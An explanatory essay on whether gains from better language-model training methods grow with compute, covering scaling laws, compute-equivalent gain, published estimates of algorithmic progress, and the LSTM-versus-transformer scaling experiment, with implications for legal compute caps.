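# Does algorithmic progress in language model training depend on scale, and would capping compute slow it?

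## What does it mean for a training improvement to depend on scale?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers feed it a vast body of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, so that it predicts the next token better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total for one model is its training compute. Researchers write it as a power of ten, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^23 FLOP.

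Developers can improve models by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from new architectures (the layout of the network), better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), and a better split of compute between model size and data. Many estimates also include gains from better training data. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

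Most such estimates assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed for training by the same factor at every scale, so a method that halves the compute for a small run also halves it for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption with experiments suggesting that the most valuable improvements reduce compute by a larger factor in larger runs. If the factor is fixed, anyone who learns a method gets its full benefit, however much compute they have. But if it grows with scale, part of what looks like progress in methods is due to the use of more compute, and a government that capped compute would also limit algorithmic gains.

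### The scaling law

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. On a text it has not trained on, the model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 3 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 5 per cent.

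Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. They also noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. Text is not fully predictable, since many words can reasonably follow a phrase like "she opened the", and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one a given author chose.

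Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the number of parameters N grows and one that shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. Training compute is roughly 6ND: each parameter takes part in a multiplication and an addition as the model processes a token, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. If a developer picks the best N and D for every budget C, the two shrinking terms fall at the same rate and the formula collapses to

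L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. A sets the starting amount of reducible loss, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast that loss falls as compute grows. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches this idea as the way to predict the gains from extra compute, data or parameters.

Move E to the other side and take logarithms, and the law becomes

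log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

This is the equation of a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where the slope is −α and the height depends on A. Plotting L without subtracting E makes the line flatten as L approaches E. Researchers must therefore estimate E before they can compare slopes, and a bad estimate can make a straight line look curved. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an E of 1.69 to their data, while Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for theirs. When Gundlach and colleagues repeated their fits with other plausible values, the exponents changed fairly little.

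Because these exponents are small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With α at 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute, and a new method that cuts the reducible loss by only 7 per cent lowers it as much as doubling the compute would.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the result of this conversion from performance to compute the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. It uses the CEG to compare techniques that raise scores on different tests, such as giving a model a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress, so both are converted into compute. The method compares two models trained with the same compute,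 C, one with the improvement and one without. It then works out how much compute, C′, a model without the improvement would need to match the performance of the improved one. The CEG is C′/C. If the improved model performs like an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the CEG is 5.

This gives one number at one scale. Davidson and colleagues calculated it at the scale used in each technique's original paper. They did not determine how it would change with training compute, though they observed that step-by-step prompting tends to help bigger models more.

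Gundlach and colleagues turned the single CEG number into a function of compute. For an old method A and a new method A′, the CEG function f is defined so that A with compute C and A′ with compute C/f(C) perform equally well, at every C where the comparison makes sense. If f(10^20) = 4, the new method needs a quarter of 10^20 FLOP to match the old method at 10^20 FLOP. The single number is the value of f at one C. A scale-invariant improvement has a roughly constant f, so one measurement at any C is enough to determine it, while a scale-dependent improvement has an f that rises or falls with C. If the old method's performance plateaus, no amount of compute lets it match the new method beyond that level, and the gain there is undefined.

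If both methods follow the scaling law with the same irreducible loss, and the exponent is α for the old method and β for the new one, then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). The gain is constant when the exponents are equal, grows with C when the new line is steeper (β > α), and shrinks when it is flatter (β < α).

### Four shapes, in invented numbers

Suppose four new methods could each replace an old method whose exponent is 0.072. The table gives each new method's CEG at three budgets, where the budget is the compute the old method uses.

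| New method | Its exponent | CEG at 10^18 FLOP | CEG at 10^20 FLOP | CEG at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel shift | 0.072 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steeper slope | 0.100 | 2 | 7 | 50 |
| Shrinking gain | 0.063 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Crossover | 0.100 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 13 |

In a parallel shift, as in the older estimates, an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. On the log-log chart, the new line stays the same distance to the left of the old one.

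At 10^18 FLOP, the steeper method and the parallel one are each worth 2x. A laboratory that tested them only at that scale would underestimate the steeper method by a factor of 25 at the largest scale in the table. The exponents are invented but plausible. Their ratio is nearly the same as that of the two exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.067 for the LSTM (the recurrent network that led language modelling before 2017) and 0.093 for the transformer that replaced it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a more extreme illustration, a method worth 2x at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000x at 10^25.

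The shrinking gain is the best of the four in a small experiment and ties for worst in the largest run. With more compute, it falls below 2. The two straight lines have different slopes, so they must cross, and they do so at 10^25 FLOP. Beyond that point, the change makes training worse. Data filtering may be a real example. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps at low compute and does harm once compute is plentiful.

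In the crossover case, a CEG of 0.5 means that the new method needs twice the compute of the old one to do equally well. It breaks even at a little over 10^19 FLOP and does better above that. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found something like the first half of this pattern. The advances it classes as "compute-dependent" did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse, whereas the others helped at every size tested. Worse results in a small model are consistent with a crossover, but they don't prove that a large model would improve.

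The steeper slope and the crossover are the same pattern seen over different ranges of compute. The steeper method in the table also does worse than the old one below about 10^17 FLOP, so whether a method "fails at small scale" depends partly on how small the experiments are. Real curves may also not be straight lines, and a gain may narrow over one range of compute and widen over another.

The function f gives the gain at a given amount of the old method's compute, but a legal limit applies to the run that a developer actually carries out, with the new method. For the steeper method, a gain of 50 at 10^23 FLOP means that a new-method run of only 2×10^21 FLOP matches an old-method run of 10^23. A developer who spends the full 10^23 FLOP on the new method gets a model that the old method could match only with about 230 times as much compute. Both figures are correct and describe the same pair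 of lines, so a claim about gains "at 10^23 FLOP" needs to specify which method's compute is meant.

### Loss and benchmarks can disagree

So far the measure of performance has been loss, but people buy models and worry about them because of what they can do. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If every benchmark score depended only on loss, two models with equal loss would have equal scores. The old method would then need the same amount of compute to match the new one on either measure, so the CEG would be the same.

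The two measures differ when a method improves some abilities more than its effect on loss would suggest. The clearest example in Davidson and colleagues is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Its CEG was over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many more. No single figure describes that improvement, and its dependence on scale need not be the same on each test.

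Loss depends on the text researchers measure it on and how they split that text into tokens, so it is awkward to use for evaluating better data or better tokenizers. It is also a measure of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text, and it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Benchmarks measure usefulness more directly, but developers can tune a model to them, and Epoch AI suspects that this makes measured progress look somewhat faster than it is. The cleanest evidence on scale dependence therefore comes from loss and concerns architectures. The evidence is thinner for later techniques. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale but concedes that nobody has measured a CEG function for it.

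### Benefiting from an improvement, and finding it

"This method needs a lot of compute" can mean that the method helps only in large runs, which is a fact about the CEG function, or that researchers had to use a lot of compute in experiments to develop the method and confirm that it worked. People often confuse the two meanings.

An improvement can take little compute to find and still help most in large training runs. The transformer is an example. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute for all the training runs in the paper that introduced it and got about 4×10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the compute Hoffmann and colleagues used to train their 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Yet if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer's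 advantage over the LSTM was still growing at the scale of the larger run.

A dispute on the forum LessWrong stems from the same ambiguity. The post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* claims that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter replied that the three largest advances the post identified had all started at tiny scale, and that what matters is whether careful small experiments can predict the gains at large scale.

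The toy crossover shows why that reply has some force. The new method needs nearly four times as much compute as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, but only twice as much at 10^18. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would discard the method, but one who ran both and drew the lines would see them converging and might well pursue it. The extrapolation could still be wrong, because the lines may not stay straight at larger scales. This is why Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would obstruct the discovery of gains as well as their use.

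Both questions matter for a legal limit on compute. A limit can keep developers from training runs large enough to benefit from a known improvement, and it can leave too little compute for the experiments that would find new ones. Which of these effects it has depends on how the law is written.

A run cap limits the compute of any single training run. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set this cap at 10^24 FLOP. A developer with enough chips could still run a thousand experiments at 10^22 FLOP each, so research would continue, except on methods whose benefits appear only above the cap. A research compute limit covers all the compute a developer uses in a given period, including experiments. Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month, which would allow one run of that size or a thousand runs of 10^18, with failed experiments counting toward the limit.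 He also considers a hardware cap, which restricts how many chips a developer may own and therefore how fast it can compute.

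## How much algorithmic progress is there to explain?

Most of this debate starts from an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 in the decade to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made this estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which examines how much of the improvement in language models came from training them better and how much from training bigger ones. They gathered results for over 400 models on three standard test texts. The analysis needed each model's loss on the test text, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, which were all available for about 231 of the models.

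They then fitted a version of the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues in which parameters and tokens count for more the later a model came out:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at a rate of a + b. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, that compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a reduction of about 2.7x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x.

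Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold figure by extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, and they note that their data contain no gain of even 10,000x. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012–2023.) The total is also very uncertain because differences in the halving time compound. Over nine years, halving the required compute every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190x, while halving it every 4.5 months gives about 17 million. The true gain could therefore be a hundred times smaller than 22,000x.

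The formula also assumes the parallel shift, because a and b are the same for small and large models. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as their preferred version, so they could not tell from the data which kind of progress had taken place. They warned that recent innovations might do little or nothing in much smaller models.

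### Selection bias

The fit assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this is hard to believe and that differences in algorithm quality can distort the result, because developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the gain to data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If a developer with better methods instead stops at a modest dataset because it is already ahead of its rivals, the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the gain to the passage of time.

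Whitfill makes a rough estimate of the size of the problem by comparing exponents. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent on training data at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit puts it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Because the rate is exponential, dividing it by nine means taking the ninth root of the growth factor. If the correction held for the whole estimate, 3x a year would become about 13 per cent a year, and 22,000x would become about 3x.

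This is probably too harsh. Leaving the irreducible loss out of the preferred fit flattens the measured slope, which explains at least part of the low exponent. But it also shrinks the measured effect of time in about the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. Ho and colleagues report that including the irreducible loss doesn't change their halving times in practice. Whitfill also cautions that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

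The general objection still stands, though, and the bias it describes can make the estimate too low or too high. Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45 per cent a year. The fit returned 16.5 per cent when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 per cent when they tended to use less (−0.5). The exact figures depend on how much developers' methods differ, which nobody knows.

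### Newer models, faster estimates

One way to reduce the bias is to compare models that the same developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for three families of Meta's Llama models. They first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, C, and then assumed that

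C = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. The Llama families gave them an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from four models per family. Llama 2 alone implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. The rise in b is uncertain too: with k held at the Llama 2 value, the 95 per cent interval still runs from 1x to 10x a year. Their other methods gave central estimates from 2.7x to 20x. They also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, which produced rates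 from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. In their example of how such comparisons go wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one-month gain to a full year gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The post uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60x.

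The results for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the full post appeared, argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used vast compute to make up for weak algorithms. The author reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought such a wide spread suggested the method was unreliable. The author doesn't take the headline figure at face value either, and expects about 20x over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

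Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how fast others can reproduce a capability that already exists. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and they know the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from, may be slower. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a regulator who wants to know how soon a model below a compute threshold will match today's models above it, but some catch-up depends on somebody having trained the larger model first.

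Epoch AI's 2026 review collects these estimates. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, guesses 10x a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, but says the guess might change from day to day. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives a far lower estimate for a narrower set of improvements. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than 10x, excluding the transformer itself and the correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Its author acknowledges having no experience training language models.

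| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, judged by loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, judged by benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |
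| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018, author's guess | Up to 1.3x | None |

The newer estimates are higher partly because benchmark scores include the effects of reasoning training, data chosen to suit the tasks, and tuning to the tests. "Several-fold a year" is a fair summary of the broad measures, but none of these numbers is precise enough to report to a decimal place.

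### Later models were also larger

All of these estimates share a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Developers adopted new methods while also scaling up, and the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1x a year. If a method saves more compute in larger runs, its benefit keeps growing with scale even after everyone has adopted it. On a chart against time, that growth looks as if developers kept inventing new methods.

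*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody improved the algorithms in between. A study that attributes progress to the passage of time would find an extra tenfold gain over seven years, or nearly 40 per cent a year.

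The same thing can happen inside the 2024 regression, which uses a single slope for the old and new architectures. If transformers benefit more from compute than this slope implies, larger transformers will do better than the regression predicts from their size. Because the larger transformers also came out later, the regression would attribute this extra performance to their release dates.

To separate the effects of time and scale, researchers would need models trained with old methods at modern scale, or with new methods across a wide range of scales. Developers had little reason to spend a 2023 budget on a 2015 architecture. If k had changed over time, gains would depend on scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to check this but had too few frontier models at different scales, so they assumed that k had not changed.

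In an earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a related problem. A well-known estimate of progress could vary about tenfold depending on the performance threshold that researchers picked. Algorithms seem to have contributed little when the threshold is easy, because old models can reach it with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain almost all of the progress when it is hard.

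### The same models can improve by 63 per cent a year or not at all

Scale dependence causes a further problem that even perfect data wouldn't solve. A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an old one, so it depends on which old method is chosen. If all gains were scale-invariant, this choice would affect only the size of the gain, but when gains depend on scale, it also affects the growth rate.

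Gundlach and colleagues demonstrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models all have the same design, and each uses more compute than the last. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. The gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is a constant 2x, so its growth rate is zero.

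Both rates are correct. The first measures how quickly the extra compute needed to keep using LSTMs has grown, which doesn't matter to anyone training a model now. Researchers could measure exponential progress against the LSTM for years even if developers had no better method than the one they already used. A forecaster who projects a historical rate forward assumes that compute will also keep growing, which a cap is meant to prevent.

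### A gap of nearly 300x

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress by measuring what each known improvement contributes and combining the results. They usually do this with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component of a model to see how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on small transformers, reverting activation functions, optimizers and other components. Most changes improved compute efficiency by less than 2x. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they improved it by 7.9x at the performance a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP.

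Some important changes were hard to test this way, so their estimates come from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts (MoE), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for tokenizers. Multiplying these by the gains from the changes that were tested gives about 76x. The 2024 estimate is about 290 times larger.

Epoch AI's reviewer was also uneasy about his own guess. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, efficiency would have increased a millionfold in that time, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

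Scale dependence could close most of the gap. The small experiments measured gains at around 10^15 FLOP, whereas large models in 2023 used about ten million times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their measured slopes to that scale and get a total gain of about 3,360x, within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. They exclude data and tokenizers from this total because those estimates are so uncertain. Including them would shrink the remaining gap to about 1.3x.

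The match is suspiciously good. The extrapolation is long, and the target's confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude, so a result near its middle proves little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also points out that the sum omits methods for handling long passages, which should account for some of the progress.

Better data is a rival explanation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so what they call "algorithmic" progress includes both. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks data plays a large role, partly because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. An explanation that relies on growing compute has trouble accounting for that. Patel and Han reached a similar view of pretraining in September 2026.

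Seven years after GPT-2, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about a six-hundredth of the original training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess at the factors that multiply to this reduction: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware and 8x from better data. By this guess, better data contributed more than better learning algorithms.

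The gap might also consist of many small improvements that companies never publish. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has written that frontier companies regularly find changes worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x, and in 2025 he guessed a total of about 4x a year. Thirty-one independent improvements of 1.2x would make up a factor of 290, which doesn't sound impossible for a large laboratory. But improvements overlap, so their combined effect can be smaller than the product of their individual gains. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured individually multiply to 21.7x, but the changes together gave 7.9x. Some of the improvements that companies count may also only restore efficiency lost in moving to a larger cluster of chips. Adding those to the growth in compute would count the same gain twice.

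Finally, the 22,000x estimate may be too high. At the bottom of its confidence interval, the total is about 190x, and the gap shrinks from 290x to less than 3x without any scale dependence. There would then be less historical progress for a compute cap to have slowed than the headline figure suggests. The case for scale dependence therefore has to rest on experiments that train the old and new methods at several scales and compare their scaling slopes, rather than on the size of the gap.

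## Did the move from LSTMs to transformers pay off more in larger runs?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so their case for scale dependence rests mostly on it. The two architectures use the earlier tokens in a passage differently.

An LSTM reads one token at a time, updating a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. A name at the start of a long paragraph can affect a prediction at the end only if information about it survives every update in between. A transformer keeps a separate representation of every earlier token. Its attention mechanism compares the current token with all of them and draws most heavily on the relevant ones, so it can use information about a name 500 tokens back in one step.

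This could make the transformer's advantage grow with scale. A small model has plenty to learn from the last few tokens, such as which words tend to follow which. Once a larger model has learned these short-range patterns, more of its remaining error comes from longer-range problems, such as working out who "she" refers to. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in a token's position in the passage, with larger exponents for larger models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

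*Rethinking LLM Advancement* emphasises the other common explanation, parallel processing. An LSTM can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499, so a passage of n tokens takes n steps in sequence. A transformer in training can process all the tokens at the same time. Graphics chips perform thousands of calculations at once, and transformers use much more of that capacity than LSTMs do.

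Parallel processing lets a developer do more arithmetic per day, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed to reach a given loss, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP doesn't count this benefit. If LSTMs have a flatter slope on a chart of loss against FLOP, something other than parallel processing must explain it, and the transformer's practical advantage is larger than the chart shows.

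Attention also adds computational overhead, because doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that this overhead makes transformers impractical at low compute, but it is small for short passages. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the overhead equals the rest of the model's arithmetic only when the passage has about twelve times as many tokens as the model has numbers representing each token. Even for a tiny model with 32 numbers per token, reaching that point would take a passage of nearly 400 tokens.

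### Earlier comparisons

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the passage but could not match them on later ones. This supports the idea that access to distant tokens matters, but it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because the models compared had equal numbers of parameters rather than equal compute. That difference can matter. For example, the same paper tested a recurrent transformer that reuses its parameters, which did slightly better for its size but needed more compute per parameter.

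*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared how steeply loss fell with compute for LSTMs and transformers, though on speech rather than text. The models were trained on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. They were given a stretch of audio and predicted the next ten slices, spaced a hundredth of a second apart. The two designs differed only in whether they used LSTM or transformer layers.

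Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs and transformers both followed a power law towards the same irreducible loss. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving the reducible loss took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but they expected the transformer to overtake it if the trends continued.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) had found instead, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, that better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but left the exponent relating error to dataset size about the same within each domain. At the Chinese company Baidu, they tested six kinds of network on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained each on successively larger pieces of a dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and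 searched for the best model at each size. If their finding held generally, architectural improvements would all be parallel shifts.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with more data, while Droppo and Elibol measured how it falls with more compute. The Hestness study also came out in 2017, the same year as the transformer, and its translation system used LSTM layers plus an attention layer. The study is good evidence that most changes don't alter the exponent, but it provides little evidence about replacing recurrence altogether.

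### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tested the switch directly by comparing an LSTM that followed good practice from before the transformer, a transformer with components close to those used in 2017, and a modern transformer. They trained all three on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, using the same tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The experimenters varied scale by changing the models' width. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and became deeper as they became wider. The LSTMs ranged from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and always had one layer. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so every run reached the point where a larger model would have been a better use of the compute.

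The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, and the best rate depends on the architecture and model size. A badly chosen rate could create a false difference in slope. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues therefore tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, in short runs with 5 per cent of the recommended data. They estimated the best rate at each width and fitted a curve to these estimates to set the rates for the full runs.

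They then took the lowest loss each architecture reached at each compute level, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward.

| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so years of changes to the transformer's components barely affected the exponent. This agrees with Hestness and colleagues. The LSTM's slope is clearly flatter. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible level), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

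Both ratios come from the fitted lines, and the 7.9x falls to 5.9x when calculated from individual training runs. The 29x depends more heavily on the fit. According to the fitted line, an LSTM needs roughly 8×10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the experiment's headline comparison involves some extrapolation.

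### Extending the lines to 2023

The published fits make it possible to calculate the gain at any scale. A 2017-style transformer trained with compute C_T matches an LSTM trained with compute C_L when

39.7·C_L^(−0.067) = 74.9·C_T^(−0.089)

Solving for the ratio gives

C_L / C_T ≈ 7.7×10^(−5) · C_T^0.328

Here the gain is a function of the transformer's compute, not the LSTM's. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. The next table applies the formula at three scales using rounded parameters, so small differences from the paper's figures are due to rounding.

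| Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain | LSTM compute relative to the largest LSTM run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4×10^17 FLOP | 14x | 1.4 times |
| 10^18 FLOP | 6×10^19 FLOP | 62x | 600 times |
| 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 1.8×10^25 FLOP | 1,400x | 180 million times |

The last row is roughly the scale of a large model in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1,300x at that scale, made up of 352x from the transformer and 3.7x from a later correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes bring their total to 3,360x. The transformer and the corrected split account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930x.

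If these figures are right, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 62x gain at 10^18 FLOP, and the increase to 1,400x came only from using more compute.

Forethought made a similar calculation for all the improvements in the paper, using numbers from the paper's first version. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the required compute would have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the remaining progress came from the one-off switch from LSTMs to transformers, so these methods would have brought very little further progress if compute budgets had stayed frozen.

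### Problems with the extrapolation

Epoch AI objected that the first version extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. The LSTM line is extrapolated even further. An LSTM would need 1.8×10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which is about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment used. The line is fitted to LSTM runs between 10^16 and roughly 10^17 FLOP, so this extrapolation is based on only one order of magnitude of data.

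Gundlach and colleagues reply that their runs are only slightly smaller than those in the papers that first explored many of these methods, and that their exponents agree with other studies. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a comparison of small models, but it doesn't show that the straight-line trends continue in larger runs.

The exponents may not hold at larger scale, even for the transformer. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to much larger models implies an exponent of about 0.15, compared with 0.093 here. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, so their exponents needn't match exactly, but 0.093 is evidently not a fixed property of the transformer architecture. If the transformer's slope steepens with scale and the LSTM's does not, the true gain in 2023 was larger than 1,400x. If both steepen, it could be larger or smaller.

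#### Was the LSTM good enough?

A weak LSTM would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues used a one-layer LSTM, whereas modern networks have dozens of layers, so they repeated the scaling runs with two layers. The two-layer LSTM did worse at every scale and improved more slowly with scale, so using it would have widened the measured gap.

That settles the matter for small models but not for large ones. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. By this rule, one layer is about right for the text experiment, where widths went up to 384, but an LSTM 4,096 units wide should have about 16 layers. The extrapolation assumes that the best LSTM at each larger scale, whatever its depth, would stay on the trend line measured with one-layer LSTMs.

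The parameter counts raise another difficulty. A language model needs a table with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in small models this table can hold most of the parameters. The published settings imply that the largest LSTM had about 19.3 million parameters in the table and only 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 13 million in the table and 16 million elsewhere.

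Most of the compute in the LSTM runs went into the vocabulary table, and the recurrent layer stayed tiny. In a one-layer LSTM, the recurrent part would outgrow the table only at a width of about 6,300 units. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the scaling trend. The LSTM's measured slope may therefore reflect this imbalance as well as the limits of recurrence. The two-layer test is some evidence against the imbalance being a factor, since it moved parameters into the recurrent part and the results got worse.

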